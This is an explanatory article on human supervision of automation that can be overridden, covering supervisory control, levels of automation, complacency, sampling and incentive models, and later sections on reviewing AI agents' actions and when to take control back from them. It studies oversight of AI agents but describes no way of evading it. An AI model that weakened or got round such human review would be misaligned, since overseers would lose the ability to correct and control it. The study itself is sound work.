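# Human oversight of automation that can be overridden at any time: authority, delegation and complacency

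## What it means to supervise a machine that can be overridden

In human oversight of automation, a machine does a task and a person remains in charge of it. Airline pilots work this way for most of a flight, as do control-room staff in power stations and chemical plants. More recent examples are drivers of partly automated cars and people who use AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out many steps towards a goal. In most of these settings the person can override the machine, which means stopping or reversing its action or replacing it with their own. The value of this power as a safeguard depends on what the person does during the long stretches when they don't need to use it.

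People delegate a task to a machine when they hand it over but remain answerable for the result. The law can make them answerable. In a talk reported in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, the aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett noted that US rules hold the pilot in command responsible for the outcome of a flight however much automation is in use, even if the pilot is on the ground.

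### Supervisory control

Engineers use the term supervisory control when a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed, instead of doing the task by hand. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) wrote in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* that a supervisor gives general directives, which the staff turn into detailed action, and that the staff then summarize the results for the supervisor. In the strict sense of the term, the computer reads its own sensors and drives its own motors or valves, and the person adjusts it only now and then.

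Sheridan and Hennessy divided the supervisor's work into five functions, which are easiest to see in an example. An operator at a console has three tasks. She uses a joystick to keep a drifting marker on its target, and she switches pumps by hand to hold two tanks at the right level. A machine handles the third task, which is to read a row of engine gauges and correct any that stray. She can use a switch to take back control of the gauges at any time.

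She begins by planning what to hand over and when she would want it back. Then she instructs the machine (Sheridan elsewhere calls this teaching), for instance by entering the range in which each gauge should stay. While it runs, she monitors it, glancing at the gauges and perhaps adjusting a range without switching anything off. If a gauge strays and the machine does nothing, she intervenes by interrupting the automatic control and making the correction herself. Finally, she learns from experience. If the machine missed a fault on one gauge, for example, she has reason to check that gauge more often. She monitors and makes small adjustments frequently, but uses what she has learned to revise the plan only at long intervals.

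Sheridan and Hennessy assumed that nobody supervising a complex, semi-autonomous system can be aware of everything in it at once, and they wanted the system to alert the person to failures. The operator with the joystick has another reason to look away, because two of her three tasks go wrong if she neglects them.

### Approving, stopping and taking back

"Human control" can mean any of three powers. The operator can approve each correction beforehand, with the machine proposing it and waiting for her to press a key. She can halt a correction that the machine has started by itself, which stops that one action but leaves the gauges to the machine. Or she can throw the switch and run the gauges herself until she chooses to give them back. This last power is reassignment, which moves a whole task between person and machine.

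Approving an action, stopping one and reassigning a task make different demands on the operator. The machine determines when a request for approval appears, but she may press the key without reading it. To stop an action, she has to be watching while it happens. When she takes a task back from the machine, she has three tasks to do by hand instead of two, and she needs to know the state of the gauges to do them well.

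Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, makes a related distinction between sharing control, where person and computer work on one function at the same time, and trading it, where they take turns performing the function. Pilots trade control routinely. They often hand both lateral and vertical navigation to the automation in cruise, then take one back for the descent even though nothing has gone wrong. On some aircraft, a pilot can also share control by adding force to an autopilot manoeuvre that seems too weak, which changes the machine's action without ending it.

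Some machines are harder to override than others. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, contrasts the Airbus A320 with the MD-11 and Boeing 777. A pilot can exceed the A320's flight limits only by turning off certain flight computers, whereas the other two aircraft have "soft" limits that the crew can override. The dispute over which design is right is about final authority, the right to have one's decision carried out when person and machine disagree.

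Two further terms describe what happens if the person does nothing. Under management by consent, the machine acts only after the person approves, while under management by exception, it acts unless the person stops it. The Patriot air-defence missile can operate either way. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe a semi-automatic mode in which an operator must approve each launch, and an automatic mode that gives the operator about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. If the operator is inattentive, the missile is not launched in the semi-automatic mode but is launched in the automatic one.

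Both terms have a place on the best-known scale in the field, which Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, devised while studying remotely operated underwater vehicles. In the simplified form that later authors reprint, it has ten levels:

| Level | What the machine does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The whole task |
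| 2 | Lays out all the options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Taking the suggestion or not, and acting |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion after approval | Approving (management by consent) |
| 6 | Acts after a fixed time unless vetoed | Vetoing in time (management by exception) |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Reading the report |
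| 8 | Acts, then reports on request | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, then reports if programmed to | Reading whatever arrives |
| 10 | Acts alone | Nothing |

The operator at the console does not fit neatly at any level of the scale. Her situation resembles level 7 because the machine corrects the gauges without giving her time to veto, and the display then shows her the result. It differs because she can take away the machine's whole job, while at level 7, as the National Research Council reads it, the person cannot influence the decision. The scale ranks how a single decision is handled, so reassignment is better thought of as the power to move along the scale, in her case from level 7 to level 1 with one switch.

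A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore proposed in 2000 that designers set a separate level for each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Inagaki applies this to the collision-avoidance system on airliners. The system detects the other aircraft and assesses the danger by itself, but its advice to climb or descend is at level 4, because the pilot may disregard it and has to fly the manoeuvre.

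In these terms, consent and exception both put the person between decision and action, but exception limits the time they have to intervene. Neither gives the person control over the two earlier stages, which supply the evidence for an override. Inagaki describes a case in which designers withhold that evidence on purpose. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft reaches about 400 feet, to avoid distracting the crew at the worst moment. This is probably good design, but it means that a crew's grounds for acting can depend on what information the automation passes on.

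### Four ways of failing to watch

Complacency, automation bias, vigilance decrement and boredom are different conditions, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Writers on automation nevertheless use the terms almost interchangeably.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than is warranted, so that its failures are missed or noticed late. Suppose the tanks are giving trouble and the operator is busy with the pumps for four minutes. The machine stops correcting the gauges in the first minute, and she notices only in the last. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, reports that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. Someone who seldom checks a machine that almost never fails may be dividing her time sensibly, in which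 case she is not complacent.

Automation bias is following a machine's advice, or treating the lack of an alert as a sign that all is well, instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. If a display reports a fault in the left pump and the operator shuts that pump down, although she could see that the right-hand tank is the one emptying, she makes what researchers call an error of commission. Failing to act because the machine raised no alert is an error of omission. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues say that incorrect advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice exposes complacency. That distinction is workable in an experiment, but an operator who misses a fault because no alert came could fall under either heading. The 2010 review treats the two as overlapping, with attention central to both. Parasuraman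 and Riley group both under "misuse", or overreliance, and contrast this with "disuse", the neglect of automation that commonly follows too many false alarms.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection of rare signals the longer a person keeps watch. It can occur even when there is no automation to trust or distrust. For example, a radar watchkeeper might detect most faint echoes in the first ten minutes but fewer an hour later.

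Boredom is the unpleasant feeling of wanting to be engaged but finding that the task cannot hold one's attention. It need not lead to missed signals. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Bainbridge uses the example to make a point about skill and status in a job that is both "very boring" and "very responsible". It also shows people using their power to take back a task when nothing was wrong with the machine.

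### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. It draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment. The argument starts from a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and gains the new tasks of checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it does not.

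Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens at the source being watched. She concludes that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and must be left to an alarm system, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. That phrase, "humanly impossible", overstates the finding, because detection declines over time but people still catch some signals. The practical conclusion is much the same, though, for a plant where missing one fault in ten is unacceptable.

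Companies install the computer because it decides faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria. Even an alert supervisor then has no way to check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make these decisions, it is hard to see why it would be good enough to approve them.

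Taking over from the automation is also hard. A practised operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate. Physical skills and knowledge of the plant fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again, and will not be able to tell whether a strange response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators are also likely to take over when something unusual is wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running does. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

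To take over, an operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator called to act at once has no time for this.

Bainbridge proposed remedies including a short period of hands-on control in every shift, practice on simulators, and automatic systems that "fail obviously". Obvious failure is hard to achieve because a good automatic controller compensates for a developing fault, hiding the trend until it can no longer compensate. More reliable automation also gives operators less practice on the job, so the employer has to provide more of it by other means.

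This argument does not depend on whether the operator has permission to intervene, and Bainbridge's operators did have it. It does not directly answer whether being free to take the task back at any moment changes how a person watches.

### What a successful override requires

In the simplest override in Sheridan and Hennessy's report, a lift attendant sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button. The override works because the passenger is in plain view, the attendant knows what the door is about to do and has no reason to hesitate, the button is within reach, and holding the door is clearly better than closing it. In general, an override prevents harm only if the person notices that something is wrong, understands it, decides to step in, acts in time, and does better than the machine would have.

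Silent failures are the hardest to notice because they trigger no alarm, so somebody has to find them by looking. The stuck gauge at the console is an example.

An operator can see a reading without understanding what it means. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* says that before intervening, the operator must estimate the state of the system and judge whether it needs human skill. Cummings and colleagues use a common three-part account of situation awareness: perceiving the important cues, comprehending the situation, and projecting what will happen next. An operator who only perceives the cues knows that a gauge is high but not whether it will soon cause a problem.

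Whether a person steps in depends on how much they trust the machine. Sheridan and Hennessy stress that people act on how trustworthy the machine seems, whatever its actual reliability. They mention a 1982 study by Wood in which fairly inexperienced operators chose to let a computer do a task, although readily available evidence showed that they could do it better and faster themselves.

People disagree about how much time is enough to exercise a veto, at least for weapons. The policy group ARI, in *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, proposes a gap of at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack. Cummings and colleagues judged the Patriot's 15 seconds too short to identify false targets and confirm by other means whether an aircraft was friendly. The two positions are compatible if five seconds is only a minimum, but a crew could have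 three times that long and still be unable to do the checks that the veto depends on.

Even when a person overrides the machine promptly, they can make things worse, because they may be out of practice or the machine may have been right. A full account of the power to override has to weigh these mistaken interventions against the harms that overriding prevents.

An override succeeds only if the operator notices the failure, understands it, decides how to respond, acts in time and acts well. If p₁ is the chance of noticing the failure, and p₂ to p₅ are the chances of completing each later step given the steps before it, the chance of success is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅. With an invented but generous figure of 90 per cent for every step, the override would succeed about 59 per cent of the time. The override switch mainly helps with the fourth step, acting in time, because it ensures that the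 machine gives way once the operator acts. It can help with the other steps only by changing how the operator behaves before using it.

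## Models of how much a supervisor should watch

A person who can stop a machine at any moment still has to decide how often to check it. Checking more often catches failures sooner but takes attention away from other work. Engineers have modelled this trade-off since the 1950s, and economists have asked how much effort someone with the right to overrule will put into finding out when to use it. Their models describe an ideal supervisor and are useful mainly as the standard needed to judge whether a real person watched too little.

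### Sampling models

The earliest models concern people reading instruments. In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) treated attention as a single channel that handles one source of information at a time. After each glance at a dial, the observer becomes less certain of its value, partly because the needle moves and partly because the observer forgets the reading. Once the uncertainty passes a threshold, the observer looks again.

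For an observer who wants to know the reading at every moment, a theorem from communication engineering gives the minimum rate of looking, which is twice the highest frequency in the signal. If the needle's fastest full swing takes 20 seconds, it needs a glance every 10 seconds. The length of each glance depends on how precisely the observer must read the dial. If A is the typical size of the needle's movements and E is the error the observer can tolerate, a glance takes K log₂(A/E) + C seconds, where K is the time needed to take in one bit of information and C covers moving the eyes and a minimum fixation. An instrument whose highest frequency is W therefore takes up this share of the observer's time:

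2W × [K log₂(A/E) + C]

Adding up the shares for a whole panel shows whether one person can watch it. If the total is more than 1, they can't.

Most supervisors only need to know whether a value is too high, too low or acceptable, which Senders and colleagues called "check-reading". Such an observer weighs the burden of looking against the harm of a value outside its limits, and looks when the value is likely enough to have strayed. When to look again therefore depends heavily on the previous reading. The supervisor can wait if the gauge was in the middle of its range, but needs to check again almost immediately if it was close to a limit.

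People do seem to watch in roughly this way. In an experiment by Senders, five people watched six dials and glanced more often at those with faster-moving pointers, in proportion to the signal's bandwidth. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) repeated the experiment with 86 people and modern eye-tracking in *Visual sampling processes revisited*, and found that when people looked depended on what the pointers were doing, rather than following fixed intervals.

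A pilot has to consider more than bandwidth when choosing which instrument to read, because a fuel gauge hardly moves but an unexpected reading on it can be disastrous. Carbonell (1966), in *A Queueing Model of Many-Instrument Visual Sampling*, therefore modelled the instruments as a queue ordered by risk. The risk of leaving an instrument unread combines the chance that it has passed its limit with how serious the consequences would be if it has. The pilot reads the instrument with the highest risk at that moment, while the risk on all the others keeps growing. Senders, Carbonell and Ward (1969), in *Human Visual Sampling Processes*, compared this model with the eye movements of three pilots in a flight simulator and described the statistical match as "very encouraging".

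A queue also means that even a careful observer will miss some events. Someone with a single dial and no distractions would catch nearly every event on it. With two dials, an event on one can begin and end while the observer is reading the other. Senders and colleagues meant this theory for operators near the limit of their capacity. They set aside underloaded operators as harder to analyse and, for many practical purposes, less important. That is a serious gap here, because people who supervise reliable automation often have too little to do.

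Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, added the supervisor's power to act. His supervisor resets the controls after each look, using the best information available, and chooses how long to wait before the next one. The value of a look, estimated beforehand, is how much it is likely to improve the next decision, averaged over everything it might show. A look that could not change what the supervisor does therefore has no value. *Supervisory sampling and control* compared people with the best strategy in a prediction task and found that they departed from it in several consistent ways.

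### A simple rule for how often to check

A simplified version of the problem has an exact answer. Suppose the operator looks at the automated gauges every T minutes. Each look causes a loss of c, because her control of the joystick and the pumps suffers while she looks away. Failures occur at random at an average rate of λ per minute, and each causes a loss of k for every minute it goes unnoticed. When she sees a failure, she overrides the machine and the loss stops.

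Her looks cost c/T per minute. A failure is equally likely to begin at any point between two looks, so on average it runs for T/2 minutes and costs kT/2. With λ failures per minute, the total is:

cost per minute = c/T + λkT/2

A longer interval saves on looking but lets failures run longer. The best interval is the one at which a small change in T makes no difference to the total, so that −c/T² + λk/2 = 0. Solving for T gives:

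T = √(2c/λk)

With c = 1 and k = 10, a minute of unnoticed failure counts as much as ten looks. The table compares a machine that fails once in 100 minutes with one that fails once in 10,000 minutes.

| | One failure per 100 minutes | One failure per 10,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval between looks | 4.5 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Total cost per minute | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| Average time a failure runs | 2.2 minutes | 22 minutes |
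| Average cost of one failure | 22 | 224 |

The more reliable machine is clearly better, since the total cost falls tenfold, but each failure now lasts ten times as long and does ten times as much damage. An investigation of one of these failures would find that the operator had followed the rule exactly and had not looked at the gauges for up to 45 minutes.

In this model, the power to override makes looking worthwhile, because noticing a failure would be useless if the supervisor could not stop it, but it does not justify constant watching. If she can override more easily or effectively, the best interval between looks changes only if c or k changes, and it varies only with the square root of either.

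The overall loss also changes little with the interval between looks. Looking half as often as she should raises an operator's overall loss by only 25 per cent, although each failure lasts twice as long. This makes it hard to tell a slightly careless supervisor from an ideal one by their results.

The choice of interval depends on whose losses are included in k. If the operator's employer or the public bears most of the harm, her own k is too small. Someone who bears a hundredth of the damage would choose an interval ten times longer than the one that is best for everyone. Wiederholt (2011) modelled a related problem in which people can process only limited information. They are unprepared for a situation if it is improbable and the right response to it has little to do with the right response in normal times. Taking over from a machine that almost never fails meets both conditions. Wiederholt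 also worked out when society would be better off if people thought more carefully about such events than they choose to.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule assumes that damage builds up steadily and stops when the operator steps in. If a failure instead does nothing for w minutes and then causes an irreversible loss L, an operator who looks every w minutes catches each failure in time and loses c/w per minute to looking. An operator who never looks loses λL per minute to failures. No interval longer than w is better than both of these options, so the operator should either look every w minutes or not look at all.

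With w = 2, c = 1 and one failure per 100 minutes, looking is worthwhile if the loss outweighs 50 looks. If failures are 100 times rarer, the loss has to outweigh 5,000 looks. When the damage is immediate, looking does not help, however often the person does it. The person would have to approve the action beforehand, or the designer would have to make it impossible.

Some silent failures stay hidden even when the operator looks. If each look has a 50 per cent chance of revealing the fault, the best interval in the first example shortens from 4.5 minutes to about 2.6. That calculation is optimistic because it treats each look as independent. If a sensor is stuck at a normal value, checking it more often wastes attention, and the operator needs a different source of evidence to detect the fault.

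The failure rate, λ, is the hardest quantity to know. If the machine has run for 1,000 minutes without a failure, its true rate could be close to zero, but it could also be 3 per 1,000 minutes, since a machine with that rate would get through such a run about 5 per cent of the time. The supervisor should look about every 8 minutes if the rate is 3 per 1,000 minutes and about every 45 if it is 1 per 10,000, and the record is consistent with both. If failures are silent, she learns about them only by looking, so checking less also gives her less evidence that she should check more.

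### Whether a missed failure shows complacency

In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missing a failure does not prove that an operator was complacent, because an optimal sampler would also miss some. If the optimal interval between looks is 4.5 minutes, an operator who keeps to it has a 55 per cent chance of missing a fault that appears for two minutes and then clears. If the optimal interval is 45 minutes, the chance is about 96 per cent.

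To show complacency, a critic needs a benchmark for correct monitoring and evidence that the operator looked less often than the benchmark requires. Moray and Inagaki also thought the word puts blame in the wrong place. They wrote that complacent-looking behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design", in a passage reproduced in *Complacency* by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. If a designer gives one person too many things to watch, that person will inevitably miss some.

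Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to supply a benchmark for monitoring in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then compared this with data from earlier experiments. People who worked with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

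In one model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. The square-root rule instead gives longer intervals between checks for more reliable machines. So two reasonable benchmarks can give different results on whether someone who relaxes in front of a reliable machine is at fault, and those results depend on the costs the analyst assumes.

A narrower benchmark avoids some of this difficulty. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. For each diagnosis, the researchers listed the readings needed to confirm it and scored participants on the share they looked at, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The relevant readings follow from the system's design, so no one has to guess at failure rates or costs.

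Their results also show that looking at the right information is not enough. A fifth of the participants who followed a false diagnosis had called up every reading they needed to prove it wrong, but failed to understand the readings or act on them. This was only a handful of cases, since the analysis included 23 people.

Moray and Inagaki's argument is logically correct, but it doesn't show that any operator was blameless. In a real control room, people rarely know c, k or λ well enough to calculate the right interval, so they usually can't show whether the operator was watching enough. An investigator can often establish whether she had any realistic chance of seeing the fault, given her other duties.

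### Why most stops can be wrong

The models so far assume that an operator who looks can tell a failure from normal running. A reviewer of an AI agent's actions often has to judge whether each one is dangerous, and will sometimes be wrong. If dangerous actions are rare, most of the actions that even a good reviewer stops will be safe.

Suppose that an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 5 are dangerous. The reviewer catches 80 per cent of the dangerous actions and wrongly stops 5 per cent of the safe ones. She therefore stops 4 dangerous actions and about 50 safe ones, so about 7 per cent of her stops are right. This is the base-rate problem, in which the rarity of dangerous actions affects the result more than her skill in spotting them. If she caught all five, the figure would rise only to about 9 per cent. If she still caught four but wrongly stopped only 0.5 per cent of the safe actions,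 it would rise to about 45 per cent.

Her review is still useful because it reduces the share of dangerous actions from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 950 among those she lets through. On these numbers, stopping actions is worthwhile if the benefit of preventing a dangerous one outweighs the harm of about 12 wrongful stops. It easily does when the agent has access to a company's payroll.

It would be natural for a reviewer to become more lenient after repeatedly holding up harmless actions while colleagues wait for the work. She would then also miss more of the dangerous ones. An agent that takes fewer dangerous actions makes this problem worse. If only 1 action in 2,000 is dangerous and she reviews just as well as before, fewer than 1 in 100 of her stops will be right.

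### How authority affects effort

Whether someone keeps checking under these conditions depends partly on incentives. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole set out the basic economic model, for managers and subordinates, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision, which goes to whoever has the relevant information. A manager who has not studied a proposal will usually approve it if the subordinate's interests are close enough to her own, because picking an alternative blindly would be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, although the manager keeps formal authority.

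The manager chooses how much effort to spend on becoming informed. A stripped-down version of the model shows what happens when a machine takes the subordinate's place. Let q be the chance that the machine's proposal is the best option, and let E be the chance that the supervisor works out the best option for herself. The right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and her effort costs E²/2. If she works out the answer, she uses it, and otherwise she accepts the machine's. Her expected payoff is:

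E + (1 − E)q − E²/2

The supervisor's payoff is highest when E = 1 − q, where E is the probability that she works out the answer herself and q is the probability that the machine is right. If the machine is right half the time, she works out the answer half the time, and 25 per cent of final decisions are wrong. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, she works out the answer only 10 per cent of the time, and 9 per cent of final decisions are wrong. The more accurate machine leads to far fewer wrong decisions, but her chance of correcting a mistake when it makes one falls from 50 per cent to 10, even though her right to overrule it is unchanged.

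In Aghion and Tirole's full model, close supervision has another drawback. Subordinates who expect the manager to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects, so she may do better to leave them alone. Being overruled does not discourage a machine, so its supervisor has one less reason to hold back. Aghion and Tirole also find that overload and urgent decisions both shift real authority to the subordinate. This applies more directly to AI, since someone supervising several fast agents faces both.

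*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans, 2020) models an organisation that decides whether a human worker or an AI has the final say, and how reliable to make the AI. The worker can put effort into learning which choice is best, but has less reason to if the AI will probably provide a good answer anyway. Making the AI more reliable can therefore make the worker less careful.

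An organisation that needs the worker's effort therefore has to preserve the worker's incentive to exert it. Athey, Bryan and Gans find that such an organisation is more likely to give the worker final authority and to invest less in the AI's reliability, and that it may even adopt a biased AI. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua later ran an experiment with recruiters to test whether better AI makes people less careful.

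A worker has more to gain from forming a judgement that will stand than one the machine can overrule. This is the best theoretical reason to expect the power to override to keep people watching. The same reasoning implies that the benefit shrinks as the machine improves. It also assumes that people know how good the machine is and respond sensibly, which leaves out boredom and misplaced trust.

### When to take control back from an AI agent

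The square-root rule treats failures as independent events that arrive at a steady rate. AI agents often don't fail this way, because a mistake can stay in the material an agent works from. A coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result then makes its next diagnosis worse. *When Should a Human Take Back Control* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) presents a model built around this pattern.

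They represent errors with a Hawkes process, a type of model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of more events. In its simplest form, the error rate at time t is:

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the background rate, the tᵢ are the times of past errors, and φ is the extra risk each one adds, which fades over time. If a recent error has quadrupled the rate, the square-root rule would halve the interval between looks. Yan and colleagues distinguish false beliefs about the project from invalid actions, and an error of either type can lead to more of both.

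An exploratory analysis of two sets of records tested whether past errors help to predict later ones. One set contained coding sessions from GitHub, with 52 errors in the 78 sessions held out for testing. The other contained 950 runs of agents on tasks with conflicting goals. In both, a model that used the history of errors predicted new ones better than a matched model without it. The error labels in the coding sessions are provisional, and the result doesn't prove that one error causes the next, since a difficult stretch of work could produce several.

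In the model, a person either directs the work with AI assistance or leaves the agent to work alone. While in charge, the person chooses what to do and how much to check, and at all times chooses how urgently to hand the work over or take it back. The aim is to maximize the value of the results minus penalties for human work, checking, instability and handovers. Yan and colleagues trained a policy to make these choices in a simulated project, using reinforcement learning and a record of past errors in which older ones count for less.

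The learned policy tended to take control after a run of errors and hand it back after a quiet period. When the agent began in charge, the policy scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the agent in charge throughout (higher is better). When the person began in charge, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for permanent human control. A similar policy without the timed record of errors scored −97.2 when the person began in charge, so switching control was worse than never delegating unless the policy made good use of the agent's recent history.

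The best amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. When the agent started in charge, the person had control for 46 per cent of the time in the standard case, 0.9 per cent when errors were half as contagious and 74 per cent when they were one and a half times as contagious. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 75 to 125 per cent of its standard value cut the person's share from 76 to 14 per cent. Higher handover fees made whoever started in charge more likely to stay there. An organisation that cannot estimate these quantities for its own agents has little basis for choosing a particular level of supervision.

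The simulation also assumes that human supervision makes errors less likely to spread. Its handovers take time, and Yan and colleagues exclude emergency stops. They also assume that the supervisor learns of each error promptly. They note that with delays, errors could pile up before the person took over, and sustained supervision might be more useful. The policy can respond only to errors that somebody has noticed, so silent failures would not trigger a human takeover.

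## Arguments over who should have the last word

Most of these models assume that the supervisor prevails as soon as she acts. Aviation engineers have argued for decades about whether she should, because a pilot and a computer can give an aircraft opposite commands when only seconds remain to resolve the conflict.

### Why the person should prevail

Charles Billings made the classic case for giving people the last word in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), written while he worked at NASA. He begins with US aviation rules, which give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority so that the pilot can meet an equally broad responsibility for safety. He treats this as an axiom and derives further requirements from it. To command, pilots must be actively involved, whether they fly the aircraft themselves or manage the automation that does. To be involved, they need a steady flow of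 information. They must also be able to monitor the automation, because it can fail, so it must normally behave predictably enough for them to notice a fault. The automation should monitor the pilots too, because people also fail. Pilots therefore need to know what the automation is set to do, and the automation needs information about what the pilots intend.

Only the axiom gives the pilot final authority. The other requirements concern whether the pilot can use that authority well, so a designer could accept them all and still let the computer override the pilot in some emergencies. The argument for the axiom has one premise about fairness and two about competence.

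The fairness premise is that people should have authority over whatever they are responsible for. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Dekker recalls Billings's argument that air traffic controllers need full authority because people will ultimately hold them responsible. But the premise requires only that authority and responsibility match, so an organisation could also satisfy it by giving the person less responsibility. The manufacturer could, for instance, answer for decisions that no human had time to make. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) doubt that it is wise to blame operators just because they held full authority, if they had hardly any time to use it. A supervisor with formal but not real authority can become what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone" that absorbs the blame (quoted in The Straits Times, *Why it’s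 hard for humans to have the final say over AI*).

Pritchett also holds the pilot responsible, but she criticizes the machines. Aerospace America reports her complaint that most autonomous systems cannot recognize their own limits and call for help, so the supervisor has to wait for something to go wrong. If she is right, a supervisor with full authority still lacks the information needed to decide when to use it.

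On competence, Billings argues that somebody on board must be free to depart from the program, because no program contains the right response to a situation its designers did not anticipate. Aircraft sometimes fail in ways that nobody predicted. His examples include the engine that broke up on a DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989, a cargo door that failed on a 747 and a 737 whose fuselage failed over Hawaii. Automation also fails unpredictably. Inagaki adds that a computer with the authority to take over may do so wrongly, so the crew would have to watch for that on top of their other work.

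This is a good argument for unforeseen situations, but designers can foresee many emergencies, such as an aircraft flying towards a mountain or an engine failing during take-off. A defender of Billings can reply that a familiar emergency may occur within an unfamiliar one, as when a damaged sensor sets off a terrain alarm. That reply supports giving the crew some way to switch the machine off more than it supports letting them prevail in every second of every emergency, because switching the machine off also takes time.

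The remaining premise is that people adapt. Billings wrote that people can pick out signals from noise, reason under uncertainty and form abstract concepts, which lets them work by analogy when experience does not cover a problem. He wrote that computers could do this only in narrow and well-understood domains, but that claim is now dated. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that plan multi-step procedures, use tools and choose actions in open-ended environments, so designers now have to compare person and machine task by task.

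Adaptation also takes time and spare attention, and operators have little of either in an emergency. Inagaki quotes the engineer William Rouse's remark that someone with the resources to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help. An overloaded operator may therefore fail to ask for help when she most needs it, and a machine that may act only on her instruction will then do nothing.

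### Warning a driver or acting for them

Inagaki and Sheridan used probability theory to work out what a designer gains and loses by letting a machine act without being asked. In one of their cases, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver behind has not responded. The computer checks whether the situation is unsafe and, if so, whether the driver is already braking. If it detects danger but no braking, it either sounds a warning or applies the emergency brakes.

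Either check can go wrong, and Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the errors are independent. Let u be the chance that the computer recognizes a real emergency, n the chance that it correctly detects that the driver is not braking, and r the chance that a warned driver brakes in time. The chances of preventing a crash are then:

with a warning: u × n × r

with automatic braking: u × n

Since r cannot be more than 1, automatic braking always prevents at least as many crashes as a warning. With invented values of 0.95 for u, 0.99 for n and 0.8 for r, automatic braking prevents 94 crashes out of 100 and a warning prevents 75.

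Both designs react to false alarms equally often, but a needless warning only annoys the driver, while needless emergency braking could cause a rear-end collision. Inagaki and Sheridan calculate the chances for safe and unsafe situations separately, so their result does not show which design is better overall. That depends on how rare emergencies are. Suppose the computer makes 10,000 checks, one of which is a real emergency with an inattentive driver, and each of the others has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm. On the figures above, automatic braking then prevents about 0.19 more crashes than a warning would, and brakes needlessly about 10 times. Automatic braking is therefore better only if preventing one crash is worth about 53 needless brakings. This base-rate problem applies as much to a machine that overrules people as to a person reviewing an agent's actions.

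A car's computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. A warning system can't wait long, because the driver needs time to hear the warning, understand it and press the pedal. Automatic braking doesn't have to leave that time, so it can act later, on more evidence. A designer who requires the driver to act therefore has to accept either more false alarms or less time for the driver to react.

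Inagaki and Sheridan's other case is harder, because the machine acts against the driver's command. A driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster vehicle coming up from behind. The computer could sound a warning, stiffen the steering wheel so that the driver has to apply more force to turn it ("soft protection"), or ignore the driver's steering for a while ("hard protection"). Hard protection prevents the most collisions, because the result doesn't depend on the driver giving way. When the computer is wrong, however, hard protection blocks a safe lane change that soft protection would let the driver complete with some extra effort.

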